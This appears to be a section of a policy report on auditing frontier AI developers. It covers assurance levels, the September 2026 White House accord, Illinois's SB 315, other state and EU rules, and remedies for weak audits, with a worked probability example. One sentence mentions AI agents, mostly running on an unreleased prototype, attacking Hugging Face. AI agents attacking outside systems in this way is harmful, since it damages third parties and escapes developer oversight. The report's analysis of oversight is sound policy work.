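In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Access | Could detect | Would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
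| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything, including weights and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
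| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Only the two upper levels are meant to catch fraud. An AAL-2 auditor can discover that a company published only its most flattering results, but assumes the company is not actively deceiving it.

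When the paper appeared, AAL-1 was already feasible, and AAL-2 was expected to be by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though Brundage and colleagues thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An audit at either level would still depend on the company's basic honesty.

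Nobody has tested the scale by hiding faults in companies and sending in auditors at each level, so the table shows what the designers hope for. The UK experiment with hidden abilities gives some reason to doubt those hopes, because being allowed to retrain the models helped the auditors only a little.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR had the interviews and internal data expected at AAL-2, but Anthropic stopped the check on how it divided its computing power, and an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to see the records of that division.

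Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the company as a whole. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly clears the best-known product but misses a riskier system elsewhere. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased prototype, which even an accurate audit of OpenAI's public models could have missed.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes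 sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord gave no dates, so the companies and the administration set deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the White House statement. The companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that January date.

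The schedule is odd because the auditor may start work a month before the company settles the standards to audit against. The committee could also hold its January meeting before the auditor has found anything. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the report two years later and still have kept its promise.

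There is no penalty for breaking the promise either. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. A signatory that knowingly hired no auditor would be committing misconduct, but anyone could detect that without an audit.

A more basic limit is the auditor's task. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls on the models work, and it could do this well without checking whether the company had told the public the truth about them.

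Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. For example, one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai has a commercial interest because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her description of the gap is easy to check against the accord and seems right. Her remedies, which include minimum qualifications for auditors and accreditation where appropriate, deserve more caution because they would steer work towards firms like hers.

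### Illinois

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is law. It covers developers that train very large models and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require such audits.

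The auditor has to check compliance with a whole section of the Act, not only with the framework. One clause of that section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the section therefore requires the auditor to look for a form of misconduct. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would need evidence of what the company knew.

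The Act helps with this by giving the auditor a right to the unredacted version of anything the developer publishes under the Act. METR noticed what Anthropic had left out of its public risk report only because Anthropic chose to share the private one. If a developer in Illinois had published such a report to comply with the Act, it could not lawfully stop its auditor from making the same comparison.

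The Act lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, but it does not mention interviews or specify who decides what is necessary when the auditor and developer disagree. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or copies and require it to read documents on the company's premises. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they let the company see which files the auditor opens, which could expose an employee who had tipped off the auditor.

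The auditor's freedom to report is even weaker. The auditor delivers its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes, but the audit clauses do not require the developer to provide it. The clauses also give the auditor no right to contact the officials directly, and the developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality.

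The developer may redact only for specified reasons, such as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify each redaction. The Act does not assign anyone to check these justifications, though it could have assigned the auditor. METR did this kind of check for Anthropic's sabotage report.

An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, which has the same audit clauses, includes whistleblower protections and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer can be fined for having no audit, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. A bad audit result carries no penalty by itself, so the attorney general would have to build a case starting from a report that the developer had redacted.

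The same version protects safety staff who report a violation to state or federal authorities, to their managers or to colleagues with power to investigate, but it does not list the auditor. An engineer who told only the auditor would be protected only if more general whistleblower law applied.

Developers had some influence on the final text. According to the Daily Herald, legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, and moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028. The clearer qualifications improved the law, because vague ones help a company that wants a lenient auditor.

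A developer could avoid a separate Illinois audit by following a federal rule that the state accepts as equivalent, but that rule must require comparable independent audits. The White House accord does not seem to qualify, because it is voluntary and sets no standards for reporting incidents.

### California, New York and the European Union

Neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much third parties were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that had used no outside evaluators could meet the New York law's disclosure requirement by saying so (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)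 Act*).

New York and California chose to leave audits out of their final laws. The first version of New York's bill required them, and California's AI working group recommended them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but without an auditor they depend on whistleblowers, journalists or an incident to reveal such statements.

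The European Union relies more on its own officials. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026. They allow the Commission to investigate when it sees a reason, but do not subject developers to routine annual audits.

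Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code adds outside testing of the models with the most serious risks, but a developer that signs may skip this testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. EU law therefore requires no yearly audit of Meta's AI models, although Meta must pay for one of Facebook under the Digital Services Act.

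Here is how the rules compare on the six conditions. "Open" means that the text does not settle the matter.

| Condition | White House accord | Illinois | California and New York | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer. Open: who qualifies | Developer, from competent firms without a financial stake | No audit required | Commission for its own evaluations; developer under the code |
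| Who pays | Open | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | No audit required | Commission for its own evaluations. Open under the code |
| What the auditor may see | Open | Materials "reasonably necessary". Open: interviews, and who settles disputes | No audit required | Model and source code for the Commission; "adequate" access under the code |
| Who can stop publication | Open | Developer can redact, with reasons | Developer can redact its own disclosures, with reasons | Open |
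| Who gets the full report | Board committee | Developer. Open: whether regulators ever do | No audit required | Commission for its own evaluations. Partly open under the code |
| What follows from a bad report | Board committee ensures repairs; no penalty | Attorney general may sue for the breach | No report, but fines for misleading statements | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

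Illinois meets more of the conditions than the accord does, but it lets the developer select the auditor and control publication. The Commission has the strongest formal powers, but it has no duty to investigate, and its experts may never examine a developer that attracts no suspicion.

### Private or public auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms and nonprofits under public supervision. They doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed to keep up with developers.

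Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on auditing regimes in nine industries and proposed dividing AI audits between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take part directly in the safety-critical tests that need grey-box or white-box access, because those tests involve the most sensitive information and the most serious risks. Private firms under public oversight would do black-box tests and examine security and governance. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public auditors.

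The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

Public auditors have weaknesses of their own. The Institute was commenting on a proposed framework in which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, which an underfunded agency would often do. A public auditor also answers to politicians, and the current American president wants AI firms to police themselves. New York City's agency had no commercial reason to be lenient, yet it missed most of the possible hiring-law breaches that the state's auditors found.

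The division of auditing work that Stein and colleagues suggest suits dangerous capabilities better than misconduct, because it leaves examinations of governance to private firms. Proof that a company misled the public would probably be in drafts, messages and computing bills, which an auditor would find when examining governance. The power to compel evidence matters most in those examinations, as KPMG discovered at Wirecard. Private auditors could still do the routine reading if a public body received their full report and could demand any evidence they had failed to get.

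The Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a supplement to in-house expertise. This is reasonable for unknown risks, since the people who built a model usually know best where to look. It works badly for misconduct, because the in-house experts may have helped write a misleading statement.

### Secrets, cost and a shortage of auditors

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or give thieves another way to steal them. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor that worked for several rivals could also carry ideas from one to another.

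Other industries protect confidential information with clean rooms, where a small team reads the files under strict conditions, for example before a merger. OpenMined's software also lets outsiders run tests inside sealed hardware that protects both the model and the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to control how an auditor sees evidence but a poor reason to withhold it, and an even weaker one to withhold the report from a regulator that has its own duty of confidentiality.

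Cost is the weakest objection to auditing the companies that Illinois covers. Even a $5 million annual audit would cost a company just above the $500 million threshold less than 1% of its revenue. The same expense could ruin small developers, as Desai fears, but Illinois exempts them from the audit.

The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand models while assurance firms understand controls and evidence, and neither can do the whole job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for the work it can't do itself. Such teams take time to organise, and all six signatories of the accord have to hire auditors by the end of the same month.

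A small market also weakens DeAngelo's argument for trusting large audit firms. An AI auditor with three clients has little other business to lose by misreporting for one of them, and it could lose a third of its income if that client dismissed it.

### Three remedies

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to supervise AI auditors, as a board already does for the auditors of listed American companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

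Under a bill introduced in the New York State Legislature (2026) on 29 July, developers could hire only auditors accredited by a state office from 2029. The office would set the auditors' level of access and could bar their staff from going straight to work for a developer. Auditors would judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements conflicted with their findings. They would publish the summary themselves, and regulators could read the full report. These rules would close most of the gaps in the Illinois law, although the developer would still pick its auditor from the accredited firms. The bill was referred to a committee the day it was introduced and has not become law.

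A supervisor would raise the exposure probability mainly by making an auditor more likely to find what is within its reach, because an auditor who expects a review has a reason to do the work properly. It should also make auditors less willing to suppress a finding. There are so few developers that the supervisor could review every audit instead of a sample. But it can review only what the auditor has kept, which will be little if the developer forbids notes and copies. It would also have to act faster than Germany's regulator did when it penalised EY in 2023, about three years after Wirecard collapsed.

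Payment by someone other than the developer would mostly raise the chance that the auditor reports what it finds. Brundage and colleagues make it a condition of AAL-3, so an Illinois audit that the developer pays for cannot reach that level, however thorough it is. New York's law already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering it, and the Illinois bill did the same, so either state could add the auditors' fees to that charge.

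The effect would be modest without something like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors, because even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on the developer's invitation. A fixed fee also rewards an auditor for stopping early, which is another reason to supervise auditors.

A rule that counts unexplained refusal to share evidence against the developer would put more of the evidence within the auditor's reach, because withholding a document would no longer be safer than showing it. Brundage and colleagues cite two accounting standards in support, ISA 705 and the American AS 3105, but both are milder than the proposal. Under them, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one, but does not have to presume that the missing evidence is damaging.

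The milder rule may already apply in Illinois, where audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". An auditor could argue that this forbids a clean report when the developer has blocked important evidence. The developer could reply that accountants wrote those standards for company accounts, and the Act does not settle the point. A stronger presumption would need clearer wording and someone to rule quickly on whether a refusal was justified, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. Otherwise it would punish companies that withhold information for good reasons, such as national security.

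A rule against refusing an auditor's requests cannot help with evidence that the auditor does not know to ask for. For example, a company that never mentions a second model does not break the rule, because it has not refused a request.

As an invented example of how the remedies would combine, suppose that in an audit like the one in Illinois, evidence of misconduct is within the auditor's reach half the time, the auditor finds it in 40% of those cases, and 60% of findings reach someone who can act.

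| Rules | Within reach | Found | Reported | Exposure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 50% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| With a supervisor | 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% |
| With outside payment | 50% | 40% | 80% | 16% |
| With a rule on refusals | 70% | 40% | 60% | 17% |
| With all three | 70% | 60% | 90% | 38% |

The remedies add about 26 percentage points when combined, compared with about 18 when their separate effects are summed. The combined effect is larger because evidence that a company can no longer withhold is more useful to an auditor who investigates thoroughly and can speak freely.

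Even so, if 20% of developers were guilty, a clean report under all three remedies would lower the probability of a developer's guilt only to about 13%, compared with 18% under the present rules. With the remedies in place, reporting would no longer be the main weakness. Making reporting certain would raise the probability of exposure from 38% to 42%, whereas finding 90% of the evidence within auditors' reach would raise it to 57%. Finding that much depends less on the law than on methods such as reliable compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues included in AAL-3 and did not expect before 2027.
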